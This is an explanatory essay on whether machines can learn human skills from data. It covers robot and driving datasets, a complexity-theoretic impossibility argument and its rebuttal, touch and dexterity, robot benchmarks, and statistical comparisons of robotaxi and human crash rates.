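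The amount of data may also not be the main difference between children and language models. Bazin and colleagues note that models trained on 4.3 million words of conversations with children did no better on BLiMP than models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia. They take this as a sign that children and language models learn differently. If so, training a model on data more like a child's won't be enough to give it a child's sample efficiency.

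### Robots and cheap cameras

Language models can learn from text that people had already written for other reasons, but robots have no comparable archive of movements. Companies therefore pay people to demonstrate tasks, often by teleoperation, and the data grow only as fast as people can work. In *How to avoid the teleoperation trap in robotics development*, Rudin (2026) says the resulting datasets are over 100,000 times smaller than those for language and vision models. He adds that remote operation makes people move slowly and overcorrect, and that robots learn to do the same.

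Rudin heads a company that trains robots in simulation, so he has a commercial interest in the argument. His ratio also compares unlike things, because a robot that already recognises cups from photographs needs demonstrations only to learn how to pick them up. But each new shelf or door handle may require more demonstrations, and he is probably right that hiring more operators won't close a gap that large.

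Driving data are cheaper to collect, because people drive anyway and a company only has to put sensors in their cars. Tesla counted on this when it chose inexpensive cameras.

Toyota's subsidiary Woven Planet tested whether cheap camera data were good enough to help train a planner, the part of a self-driving system that decides how the car should move. It had already trained one on human driving recorded by cars with expensive lidar and radar. *Powering Data-Driven Autonomy at Scale with Camera Data* (Platinsky, Grimmett and Del Pero, 2022) reports that when recordings from pairs of cameras were added, the planner at first performed 15% worse than with the lidar and radar data alone. The perception software could not work out accurately enough from the camera images what had happened on the road, so the planner was learning from inaccurate records of good driving.

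The engineers spent nine months improving that software. The camera data then made the planner 42% better at stopping behind another vehicle and 5% better overall. With mostly camera data, the planner later performed about as well as it had with only the expensive data, and the camera equipment cost 90% less.

The early result is therefore poor evidence that planners can't learn from cameras. But it shows that data can't be measured in miles alone, since extra miles made the planner worse until the software could interpret them. The experiment compared ways of collecting training data, so it didn't test whether the finished car could drive with cameras alone.

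Tesla also used radar to train its camera-based system. The video that Karpathy described in 2021 came with radar data as well as human labels, so a car without radar could benefit from measurements taken by cars that had it.

### A proof that learning is intractable

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, argue that no practical amount of data or computing will be enough for human-like AI. They grant that thinking is a form of computation, so they accept step 2. Their target is step 5.

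They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw as many samples as she likes of situations and what people do in them. A situation s is a string of n bits. Out of all possible behaviours B, some set B_s contains those that a person might show in that situation. She has to find a program A, no longer than some limit, such that

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The fraction is the chance of being right by guessing. If people might show 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours, it is 1%. The program has to beat that by a small margin, ε(n), which may shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. The engineer needs only a non-negligible chance of success.

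The other assumptions also make her job easier. Her data contain no errors or bias, a suitable program is guaranteed to exist, and she can use any learning method, even one nobody has invented. Van Rooij and colleagues claim that her problem is still intractable, meaning that no method can solve it in a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of n. When n is 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰.

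The proof relies on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies samples that each pair a string of bits with a single bit, and promises that one of two things is true. Either a short, efficient program predicts the single bit perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to determine which. An earlier proof by Shuichi Hirahara showed that this is intractable, and the argument then goes as follows:

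1. Suppose a fast learning method M solves the engineer's problem.
2. Give M the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating each string as a situation and each single bit as the human response.
3. Test the program that M produces on fresh samples, and repeat the process enough times to rule out bad luck.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, a perfect program exists. If it doesn't, none does.

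This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible, so M can't exist. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will at best be a "decoy" that differs from people in an enormous number of situations.

In reply, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) challenges the second step of the proof. The strings in Perfect-vs-Chance needn't resemble human situations, and the bits needn't resemble human responses, so a method could learn human behaviour well and still fail on those strings. The proof therefore rules out a method that learns from almost any source of data, but an engineer only needs one that learns from people.

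Guerzhoy shows that the argument, if it were sound, would also prove that image recognition is intractable to learn. The same steps work if "human behaviour" is replaced with "the right labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a standard collection, yet neural networks learned to recognise images in 2012. The argument would apply just as well to learning whether a picture is bright or dark on average.

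Real tasks have structure that makes them easier to learn. Chess moves follow the rules of chess, and photographs contain edges, surfaces and objects. Some networks learn from images efficiently because engineers designed them to suit this structure. A cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that examples of its output don't help predict the next one. Nobody has shown that people's responses to traffic are similarly impossible to learn from examples.

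People can carry out some scrambling procedures by hand, so a few of their responses may be unlearnable. Guerzhoy considers this as a possible repair but doubts it would work. People mostly need pen and paper for such procedures, and the written steps might be in the data. If a person encrypts messages with a secret key, neither a machine nor another person can predict the result without the key.

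Guerzhoy's reply succeeds against the theorem read as a claim about human behaviour. It doesn't prove that human behaviour is learnable, and he says so. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), he adds that evolution, a physical process, did produce creatures with human language. If no physical process could tractably produce such creatures, then either a widely held assumption in computer science is false or an astronomically unlikely event happened on Earth. He also finds that many sceptical arguments about language models depend on whether the models can learn from a feasible amount of data, even when the arguments seem to be about what a computer can do at all.

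### Learning once and copying

Inefficient learning matters less when many machines can share what is learned. Each human learner has to practise for 50 hours, however many people have already learned to drive. Suppose a fleet needed all of Waymo's 13.6 million hours to learn. That would be about 3,000 hours for each of Waymo's roughly 4,500 cars, but less than 14 hours per car in a fleet of a million. A fleet of more than about 270,000 cars would need less practice per car than a person does.

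Copying is exact only between machines that are alike. A network trained with one set of cameras may misjudge distances with another, and a skill learned with one robot hand may not suit a different one. Machines can also teach each other without copying weights, but this is harder. In the 2025 BabyLM Challenge, small models that learned through feedback from larger ones generally did worse than models in the text-only tracks.

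Rudin recommends another way around the shortage, which is to let robots learn by trial and error in simulation. There they can fail millions of times without breaking anything, and engineers can add practice by adding computers. He gives no results comparing this with teleoperation. The method works best where a program can reproduce the task and score the outcome, as in Pong. A simulated street needs pedestrians who behave like real ones, and a simulated kitchen needs cloth that folds like real cloth. If the simulator gets these wrong, more practice will train the machine for conditions that differ from the real ones.

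Pooled data have worked better for driving than some experts expected. In 2021 Marc Pollefeys, a computer vision researcher, told IEEE Spectrum that trying to turn a mostly working system into a nearly faultless one just by adding data was "doomed to fail". Tesla's driverless cars are evidence against his claim, though the company changed more than the amount of data. In the same article, the computer scientist Kilian Weinberger warned more narrowly that some cases are unique and no company can train for them. His warning still applies to rare events on the road.

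Data remain scarce where few people have recorded an activity and no simulator can stand in for it, as with skilled handwork and many languages. Sharing recordings across a fleet of machines doesn't create new ones. Bazin and colleagues describe a collection of child-appropriate text in more than 45 languages, some of which have only a million words each. By Frank's estimates, a child hears a million words in one to ten months.

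## Touch, hands and the role of a body

Skilled handwork is hard to record partly because much of it depends on touch, which video doesn't capture. Critics of the heuristic often say it neglects embodiment, meaning what a body's senses and limbs contribute to ability. They use the word for two different objections.

The strong objection is that human understanding depends on having a living body. If so, a computer could not take over what the brain does, and step 2 fails. The weak objection, which applies to step 3, is that particular tasks use senses or limbs that machines lack, such as fingertips that can feel a match. This is true of many machines today, but better hardware could change that.

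### Does understanding need a living body?

Hubert Dreyfus, who doubted that anyone could write out the rules for human skill, also argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that people understand the world through their bodies. In one of his examples, seeing something as a chair means seeing it as a thing to sit on, which depends on getting tired and having a body that bends in certain places. He thought programmers who tried to write all this down as facts would never finish, and that people don't need such a list because they have bodies.

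Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch took a related view in *The Embodied Mind* (1991), describing thinking as something a whole organism does in dealing with its surroundings, rather than as information processing inside the head. Later writers in this tradition add that an organism has to keep itself alive, so food and danger matter to it in a way that nothing matters to a computer.

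Bodies do some of the work that people credit to brains. Rodney Brooks's essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025) describes two-legged mechanical models that walk down a gentle slope with no motor or controller. Human legs work partly like this, with tendons that store energy from one step and return it in the next, so a perfect copy of a person's brain would leave out part of how people walk. But engineers built the mechanical walkers from nonliving parts. The walkers are a reason to give machines suitable bodies, which is a matter for step 3.

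Language models are a better test of whether understanding needs a body. Many researchers expected that a machine could not master language without experience of the things words refer to. According to Brooks, Turing wrote in 1948 that a machine should "roam the countryside" to find things out for itself. Brooks has long favoured robots that learn directly from the world, and his slogan was "the world is its own best model" (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by iRobot co-founder Rodney Brooks*). Yet he accepts that language models became fluent without direct experience of the world, and says this astonished him too.

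General-purpose models can now also control bodies. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, one of its employees connected the model to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. The result was very good after five attempts, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. Other people used Astra to slice cucumbers and drive a car around a parking lot.

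Defenders of the strong objection can answer that these models owe their competence to people with bodies, who wrote the text the models learned from. This is probably right, but it means a machine can acquire the competence without a living body of its own. Defenders can also answer that the models produce the right words and movements without understanding them. That may be true, but step 2 is only about what a machine does.

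A more testable answer is that the borrowed competence stops helping where the body matters most. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* examines Astra's results on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated robot tasks. Astra did very well on tasks that depend on general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number. It struggled with precise movements, such as inserting tubes into a rack. Specialised robot models were better at precise movements but did worse when a task depended on meaning.

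This pattern fits the weak objection better than the strong one. The specialised models aren't alive either, so the lack of a living body can't explain why Astra was less precise than they were. A more likely explanation is that the specialised models were trained on recordings of robots moving.

### What fingertips detect

Brooks co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and has built robots for decades. His essay is about humanoid robots, which companies promote as able to take over any manual job without changes to how the job is done. He now runs a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest in the question.

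Research from 1979 found about 17,000 touch receptors in the hairless skin of a human hand, with about 1,000 of them at each fingertip. The receptors come in four types, which differ in how quickly they adapt to steady pressure and how large an area of skin they cover. Some detect the faint vibrations of an object starting to slip. Sensors in the muscles and tendons also register stretch and tension, so people can feel how hard they are pushing.

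In an experiment by Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she took about four times as long, repeatedly failing to pick up a match and fumbling to turn it the right way round.

Brooks concludes that robots will need a sense of touch for work like this. But the woman did light the match, and in a comment on the essay, a robotics researcher named Oliver points out that she found a new method within about 20 seconds, though she had never handled anything without touch before. He expects that with practice she would have become about as good as before. He adds that his group's soft robot hands can handle objects robustly without sensors, because the material moulds itself to whatever it holds.

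Another commenter mentions a woman who was born without a sense of touch but lives independently and works as a law clerk. The commenter calls her an existence proof that people can manage without touch. Brooks replies that her case shows only that people can do some tasks without it. He says nobody without touch could reach into the inside pocket of a bag, tell the objects apart and pull out the right one. He is right that an existence proof covers only the tasks the person can do. A robot might still find the right object by another method, such as using a small camera and a lamp on its finger.

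### Why video misses force

Brooks mainly criticizes Tesla and the humanoid robot company Figure, which were planning to train their robots on video of people doing chores. Tesla's workers wore helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they folded T-shirts or picked things up. Such video can show where each finger goes but often not how hard it presses.

Suppose two fingers hold a glass from opposite sides, each pressing with force F. Friction lets each finger support a weight of up to μF, where μ measures how well skin grips glass. The glass stays up if

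2μF ≥ W

where W is its weight. A 300-gram glass weighs about 3 newtons. If μ is 0.75 when the glass is dry, each finger has to press with at least 2 newtons. If μ is 0.25 when the glass is wet, each has to press with at least 6. A robot that copied a 4-newton grip would hold the dry glass and drop the wet one, although the two might look almost the same on video.

A person can feel a wet glass start to slip and tighten their grip within about a tenth of a second. A robot that relies on a camera may not see the contact at all. The head of the touch-sensor company Touchlab notes in *Handle with care* (Smith), an article from the computing company Nebius, that a robot's hand blocks the camera's view just as it grasps an object.

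Teleoperated demonstrations have a similar weakness, because operators usually feel little or none of the force on the robot's hands. Benjie Holson, a roboticist who works with Brooks, estimated in 2025 that robots trained this way were accurate to between 1 and 3 centimetres. That is enough to fold towels, which a robot can do by pinching, pulling and letting go.

### Speech and vision as precedents

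Companies that expected robots to learn dexterity from large amounts of data could point to speech recognition, image recognition and language models, which all improved enormously once engineers let networks learn from examples. Brooks thinks these are poor precedents because each relied on ways of preparing the data that people had already developed:

- **Speech.** Telephone engineers had worked out which parts of a sound signal people need in order to understand speech. Speech systems typically cut the signal into slices of about 25 milliseconds and split each into frequency bands before any learning begins.
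- **Images.** Engineers arranged the pixels in a grid and used networks that look for the same pattern everywhere in it. Kunihiko Fukushima designed an early version after reading about cells in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys.
- **Language.** Writing already divides language into symbols, which engineers divide further into common words and parts of words.

Nobody has developed a comparable way to record touch, send it over a distance and play it back. Brooks concludes that companies collecting video are collecting the wrong data.

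Brooks argues that touch data is scarce and that we don't know how to prepare it. The scarcity is the more serious problem, because a network can't learn from sensations that nobody has recorded. Once robots have good touch sensors, a network may find useful features in the raw signals by itself. Image recognition is some evidence for this, since newer networks have less built-in structure than the ones Brooks describes and do at least as well when they have enough examples.

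Researchers have started to record touch data. Brooks describes a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT in which a person wears a glove with a robot hand fixed about 10 centimetres away. The robot hand copies the person's finger movements and records what its touch sensors detect, while the person feels some of the force on the robot hand's joints. Figure's newer robot has fingertip sensors that can detect a force of three grams, according to The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty*. In a four-minute demonstration, the robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher with plastic dishes, but Figure gave no error rate.

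Brooks thinks dexterous machines are possible. When a commenter suggested other kinds of sensor, he answered that he objected only to relying on ordinary cameras. But he wrote in 2025 that the first profitable use of humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Scientific American reports that six months earlier Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, had said a solution to the wider problem was a few years away. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026*, Brooks repeats his prediction that through 2036 the dexterity of robots in real use "will remain pathetic compared to human hands".

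### Tasks meant to need touch

In September 2025 Holson published 15 household challenges for robots, which Brooks cites as examples of what robots can't do. Holson wrote that each would require new capabilities, according to IEEE Spectrum's *humanoid robot olympics*. He expected the hardest to take a year or more. Holson told Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that the company Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 within about three months, using cameras, simple grippers and no force sensors.

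The robots turned a key and spread peanut butter with the help of cameras on their wrists, though Holson had thought both tasks would require a sense of force. When a robot presses a knife into bread, the camera image can show the knife bending and the bread squashing, so it contains information about the force. This weakens Brooks's case against vision, at least for soft objects. When a robot grips a glass, the image might show its rubber fingertips flattening, but it may not show that the glass is slippery until the glass has begun to slide.

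Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports an average success rate of 52%. The company collected less than nine hours of demonstrations for most tasks, but it started with a model already trained on many other robot tasks. A comparison model without that earlier robot training never succeeded. The shortage of robot data therefore seems less severe when training on one task can help with another.

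Two of the failures were due to the gripper, which was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve and couldn't peel an orange without a tool. No amount of training would have solved either task with that gripper, so these are clear examples of step 3 failing for a particular machine.

Holson has since published a harder list, *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, which includes catching a thrown egg, opening a granola bar and sorting a hand of playing cards while holding them. He compares the robots to a three-year-old with the patience of a computer.

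### Changing the task to suit the gripper

Machines can often get the same result without human-like hands. The usual robot hand is still a pair of parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the 1960s, and one German company sells more than 1,000 varieties. Warehouse robots also use suction cups. Brooks notes that soft packaging and suction grippers have developed together, so the packaging now suits the grippers.

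Simple grippers also tend to be more reliable. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives results for an earlier Google system with both kinds of hand:

| Hand | Task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Five fingers | Unscrewing a light bulb | 92% |
| Five fingers | Screwing in a light bulb | 36% |
| Five fingers | Tying a rubbish bag | 44% |
| Five fingers | Using a dustpan | 32% |
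| Two-finger gripper | General picking and placing | 74% |
| Two-finger gripper | Precise insertion | 90% |

The tasks were different, so the table doesn't show how much of a disadvantage the extra fingers are. But it suggests that a factory should use a gripper whenever a gripper can do the job.

Brooks would agree, and he expects many specialised robots with wheels, grippers and suction cups. He objects to the promise that humanoids can do existing jobs without changes to the work. A warehouse can change its packaging to suit a robot, but a robot that helps people out of bed in a care home has to work with their bodies as they are.

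### Robots in late 2026

Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5, a robot control model, on 10 November 2026. The model controlled Apollo 2, a humanoid robot, on active Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. The robot took metal brackets out of bins of loose parts and placed them in trays in the order each vehicle required. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports that it succeeded 96% of the time in what DeepMind calls a pilot.

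The trial shows that a humanoid can do a useful picking job in a real factory, where loose parts lie at all angles, but it is weak evidence of general dexterity. Metal brackets keep their shape even when gripped much too hard, so the job requires little of the fine control that Brooks has in mind. Carolina Parada, who leads DeepMind's robotics work, said that developers have to choose between the highest accuracy in particular situations and the ability to do many tasks, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*. In the laboratory, Apollo 2 also tied a bow with its five-fingered hands, which is harder because ribbon changes shape.

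Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested whether nine general-purpose language models could control a simulated humanoid with three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The models wrote code to move the robot, while a separate controller kept it balanced. Each model had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks and could keep only its notes and code. It then made ten scored attempts in new rooms with different lighting and layouts.

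The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Every model could walk the robot to a goal without disturbing the packages around it. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the nine models got only five dishes into the rack, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

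Grasping was the main weakness. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that whenever a model put a box on a shelf, the robot had pressed the box between its palms without closing its fingers. In a separate trial with a dish, seven of the nine models broke it at least once, although they had information that it could break.

So Astra's 61 successes mostly reflect its ability to work out what to do and make simple movements. The poor results with dishes and laundry don't show that the models could never grasp well, because the models had little practice and a simulation may misrepresent how cloth and crockery behave. A person controlling the same simulated robot might also have failed, in which case the problem would be the robot's hands or camera.

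The software connecting a model to a robot can also greatly affect how well the model controls it. In an experiment Laurente-Ticong describes, Astra had to stand three bottles upright using physical robot arms. With the original control software, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts and typically took 16.6 minutes. With new software that let it adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once, the same model succeeded in all 10 and typically took 4 minutes. Even so, a model that pauses for seconds between movements can't catch a glass slipping off a table, because the glass hits the floor in less than half a second.

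### The feel of the road

Driving requires much less of the hands, but people do use senses other than sight when they drive. A car can measure most of what those senses detect:

| What a driver senses | What a car can measure |
|---|---|
| Sirens, horns and shouts | Sound, with microphones on the outside |
| Braking, turning and tilting, through the sense of balance | Acceleration and rotation, with accelerometers and gyroscopes |
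| Resistance in the steering wheel | Twisting force in the steering column |
| Bumps and loose gravel, through the seat | Vibration in the wheels and suspension |
| A skid | The speed of each wheel compared with the speed of the car |

Sensors can measure wheel slip more exactly than a driver can feel it. If the car is moving at speed v and a wheel of radius r is turning at rate ω, the slip under braking is (v − ωr)/v, which is 0 when the wheel rolls freely and 1 when it locks. Anti-lock brakes have used wheel-speed sensors for decades to detect when a wheel is about to lock, and they release and reapply the brake faster than a driver could.

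Neither a driver nor a car can feel how slippery the road is 50 metres ahead. Both have to judge it from how the road looks, the temperature and what other vehicles are doing, or brake gently to test the tyres' grip. Hearing also depends partly on interpretation. A microphone can pick up a stranger's shout that the bridge ahead is out, but the car's software has to understand the words.

Having a body also gives a driver a reason to be careful, because a crash would hurt. The idea that things matter only to living creatures is most relevant to driving here. But engineers can get similar behaviour by penalising collisions heavily in training, whether or not anything matters to the car. Waymo's cars would feel no pain in a crash, and they have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers do.

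## Doing a task once and doing it reliably

To apply the heuristic to driving, we need to know how often people crash, not just that they can drive, because step 4 is about a machine that fails no more often than people do. People crash so rarely that engineers find it hard to build a machine that matches their crash rate and almost as hard to check whether one does.

### How rarely people crash

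| Event | Human rate per million miles | Average distance between events |
|---|---|---|
| A death | 0.011 | 92 million miles |
| A crash with a serious or fatal injury | 0.23 | 4.4 million miles |
| A crash with any injury | 3.9 | 255,000 miles |

The death rate covers all US roads in 2013 and comes from *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND. The other two rates are calculated from figures that Waymo (2026) published in June for the areas where it operates. Waymo estimates that over 220 million miles its cars had 707 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. Human drivers would therefore have had about 862 (707/0.82), or 3.9 per million miles. For serious crashes the reduction was 47, or 94%, so human drivers would have had 50, or 0.23 per million miles.

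These rates depend heavily on the type of road. Kalra and Paddock give a national rate of only 0.77 reported injuries per million miles. City streets have more junctions and pedestrians than the average American mile, and Waymo also corrects for unreported crashes.

Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov measures reliability in nines. A failure probability of p is −log₁₀ p nines, so 99.9% reliability is three nines. Human drivers have about 5.4 nines per mile for avoiding injury crashes and almost 8 for avoiding deaths. The unit matters because a crash is ten times more likely over ten miles than over one, so the same drivers have only 4.4 nines for avoiding injury crashes per ten-mile trip. A car with three nines per mile would crash every 1,000 miles, or about once a month for a typical American driver.

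Dolgov estimated in the talk that Carscoops reported that each further nine of reliability takes ten times as much work as the one before. If so, the latest nine always accounts for about 90% of all the work so far, and total work is roughly inversely proportional to the failure rate. Going from a crash every 1,000 miles to an injury crash every 255,000 miles would then take about 250 times the work already done.

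A rule like this may hold because engineers learn from failures, and when failures become ten times rarer, a fleet has to drive ten times as far to encounter the same number. But simulation can supply rare situations more cheaply, and one good idea may remove many kinds of failure at once. Dolgov's factor of ten is a rough estimate from one company's experience.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose crashes happen independently at an average rate of r per mile. The chance of no crashes in n miles is then e^(−rn). If a car has driven n miles without a crash, we can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would have made that record less than 5% likely. Setting e^(−rn) = 0.05 gives rn = ln 20 ≈ 3, so the upper limit on the rate is about 3/n. For example, a million miles without an injury crash is good evidence for a rate below 3 per million miles, but not for a rate of zero.

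Kalra and Paddock used this reasoning to work out how far driverless cars would have to go to show that they cause no more deaths than people do. They treated each mile as a trial that passes without a death with probability R. All n miles pass without a death with probability Rⁿ, so the confidence is C = 1 − Rⁿ, and

n = ln(1 − C) / ln R

At a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the probability R of driving one mile without a death is 0.9999999891. To show with 95% confidence (C = 0.95) that self-driving cars are at least this reliable, they would have to drive ln(1 − C) / ln R = −2.996 / (−1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

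Kalra and Paddock concluded that no developer could prove a car's safety by test driving it before release. Google's cars had covered only about 1.3 million miles at the time. Waymo now drives about 50 million miles a quarter and could cover the required distance in less than a year and a half, though with paying passengers on board. The calculation also assumes no deaths, regardless of fault. A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, because the 3 in 3/n becomes 4.74.

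Measuring a death rate takes many more miles than putting an upper limit on it. To estimate a rate similar to the human one to within 20%, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles. Americans drive that far in about a day, so statisticians know the human death rate far better than they know any machine's. Injuries are common enough that testing for them is manageable. About four million miles without an injury would be enough to set the upper limit at the national injury rate.

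### Tesla's miles

In July 2026 Tesla announced 380,000 driverless miles without a "notable" incident. Live in the Future's *Tesla's Robotaxi Drove 380,000 Miles With Zero Incidents* compared this with a human rate of 2.78 injury crashes per million miles, from an earlier Waymo study. At that rate, human drivers would average 0.38 × 2.78 ≈ 1.06 injury crashes over the same distance, and would have none with probability e^(−1.06), or about 35%. At the newer human rate of 3.9 per million miles, the probability is about 23%. At either rate, the record was too short to distinguish Tesla's cars from ordinary drivers.

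The article estimates that Tesla needed 1.08 million miles without an injury crash, and says that one crash "resets the clock". That rule is too strict, since one crash would only raise the requirement to about 1.7 million miles.

By mid-October Tesla had reported 3.11 million driverless miles and no injuries. The rates from Waymo's June figures give these expectations for human drivers:

| Type of crash | Expected in 3.11 million miles | Chance of none |
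|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 12 | Less than 1 in 100,000 |
| Serious or fatal injury | 0.7 | About 49% |

A clean record would therefore be striking for injuries in general but would provide almost no information about serious ones. Tesla's record isn't quite clean, because its count leaves out the crash at a stop sign after which someone went to hospital. If Tesla left out only that crash, human drivers would still have had only about a 1 in 14,000 chance of doing as well.

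Waymo's record in a new city can also be too short to show whether it has fewer serious crashes than human drivers. It reported none in 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, where it would have expected about 1.2 from human drivers. There is about a 30% chance that human drivers would have had no serious crashes either. Waymo's whole record is much stronger evidence, with about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had 50.

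The accuracy of the calculation for Tesla depends on the human crash rate it uses, which comes from other streets. Live in the Future cites a Reuters report that Tesla's service areas in several of its newer cities were limited to quieter neighbourhoods outside the centre. If human drivers on those streets had a quarter as many injury crashes per mile as the calculation assumes, the expected number would fall from 12 to 3, and the chance of having none would be 5% instead of negligible.

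Robotaxi companies also report more of their crashes than human drivers do. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety estimates in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported. Until the rules changed in 2025, robotaxi companies had to report even a car that scraped its underside while turning into a car park. The institute's researchers read the reports of 736 robotaxi crashes and judged that only 22% were serious enough for a reasonable person to have told the police. Comparing raw counts therefore makes robotaxis look worse than they are.

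Another weakness is that companies have to report their crashes but not their mileage. Only Waymo supplied mileage for the institute's study, so the researchers couldn't calculate a crash rate for any other company. Companies can also choose when to publish their mileage. If a company announces its total after a good month but not after a bad one, its cars will look safer than they are, even if every figure is accurate.

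All these calculations also combine miles from different versions of the software. An update may fix a fault or introduce a new one, so a million miles driven with last spring's version are only indirect evidence of how reliable today's version is.

### Which human sets the standard

Most comparisons of machine and human driving use the average human driver, who is sometimes drunk or half asleep. Suppose drivers are alert for nine miles in ten, when they crash at a rate of r per mile, and impaired for the tenth, when they crash at 10r. The average is 0.9r + 0.1 × 10r = 1.9r. A machine that matched this average would crash almost twice as often as an alert person.

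Kalra and Paddock cite government figures in which drunk drivers are involved in 41% of fatal crashes, distracted drivers in 10% and tired drivers in 2.5%. If these groups didn't overlap, and if alert drivers would have avoided all of these crashes, removing them would cut the death rate from 1.09 to about 0.5 per 100 million miles. The true reduction would be smaller, because a drunk driver can be in a crash that drink didn't cause. On these figures, an alert driver is at most about twice as safe as the average one. Showing that a self-driving car is as safe as an alert driver could take 590 million miles without a death, compared with 275 million to show that it matches the average driver.

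The best human drivers would be an even stricter standard, but they are very hard to identify from their records. Waymo equates its 220 million miles with more than 250 lifetimes of driving, or just under 900,000 miles each. At the average rate for serious crashes in Waymo's areas, about 82% of people would drive that far without having one, so a lifetime without a serious crash doesn't show that a driver is better than average. For step 1, human driving therefore proves that the reliability of large groups is possible, but not that anyone is ten times safer than that.

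Matching the average driver is enough to confirm the heuristic, but it may not be enough to justify putting the machine on the road. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* argues for releasing driverless cars early, because widespread use would give them more miles and make them safer sooner. If driverless cars had replaced every US driver in 2013 and caused even 10% fewer deaths, about 3,300 fewer people would have died that year.

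This argument depends on the cars improving after their release, which isn't guaranteed. Machines also add a risk that the average doesn't capture, because a bad software update can make a whole fleet more dangerous overnight, while a drunk driver endangers only the people on one road. Kalra and Paddock mention cyberattacks as another new cause of serious crashes. These are reasons to want machines to beat the human rate by some margin, and the heuristic can't show that they will.

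### Adding a second sensor

Adding a sensor can improve reliability much faster than gradually improving an existing one. If their failures were independent, a camera and a lidar with three nines of reliability each (99.9%) would have six nines together (99.9999%). By Dolgov's estimate, getting the camera alone from three nines to six would take about a thousand times the work.

The gain is smaller if a single cause can disable both sensors. Let p be each sensor's chance of missing a hazard, and let β be the share of those misses that come from a shared cause, such as thick dust. The chance that both miss is then about

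βp + (1 − β)²p²

| Share of misses with a common cause (β) | Both sensors miss (p = 0.001) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 |

Suppose two sensors each miss with probability p, and a fraction β of those misses have a cause that affects both sensors. Both then miss by coincidence with probability of about p², and from a shared cause with probability βp. As p falls, p² falls faster than βp, so shared causes account for nearly all the remaining failures in a very reliable system. If 10% of misses have a shared cause, adding the second sensor can reduce the failure rate by at most a factor of ten, however good both sensors are otherwise.

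Dolgov says that Waymo processes the data from each type of sensor separately before combining them. This should prevent some software faults from affecting every sensor at once. It doesn't help with mistakes made after the data are combined, as when a Waymo car correctly detected a police officer but stopped obeying him once he was out of view. Human drivers are also severely vulnerable to a single failure, since both eyes close when the driver falls asleep.

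### How long a task a model can finish

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, has a measure that shows the gap in office work between doing a task once and doing it reliably. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task at which the model is predicted to succeed with a given probability. Length here means the time a human expert needs, and the model may be much quicker.

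To measure it, METR pays skilled people to do tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security, and records how long they take when they succeed. It then has the model attempt each task six times and fits a curve to the results. The curve has roughly the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the point where the curve crosses 80%.

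| Model | 50% success | 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (spring 2026) | About 16 hours | 3 to 4 hours |

The GPT-5 figures come from *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong post by tdo (2025). Mythos's time horizon at 80% is three hours and six minutes according to Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*, but four hours according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Newer models are stronger still, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such abilities are also getting harder to measure.

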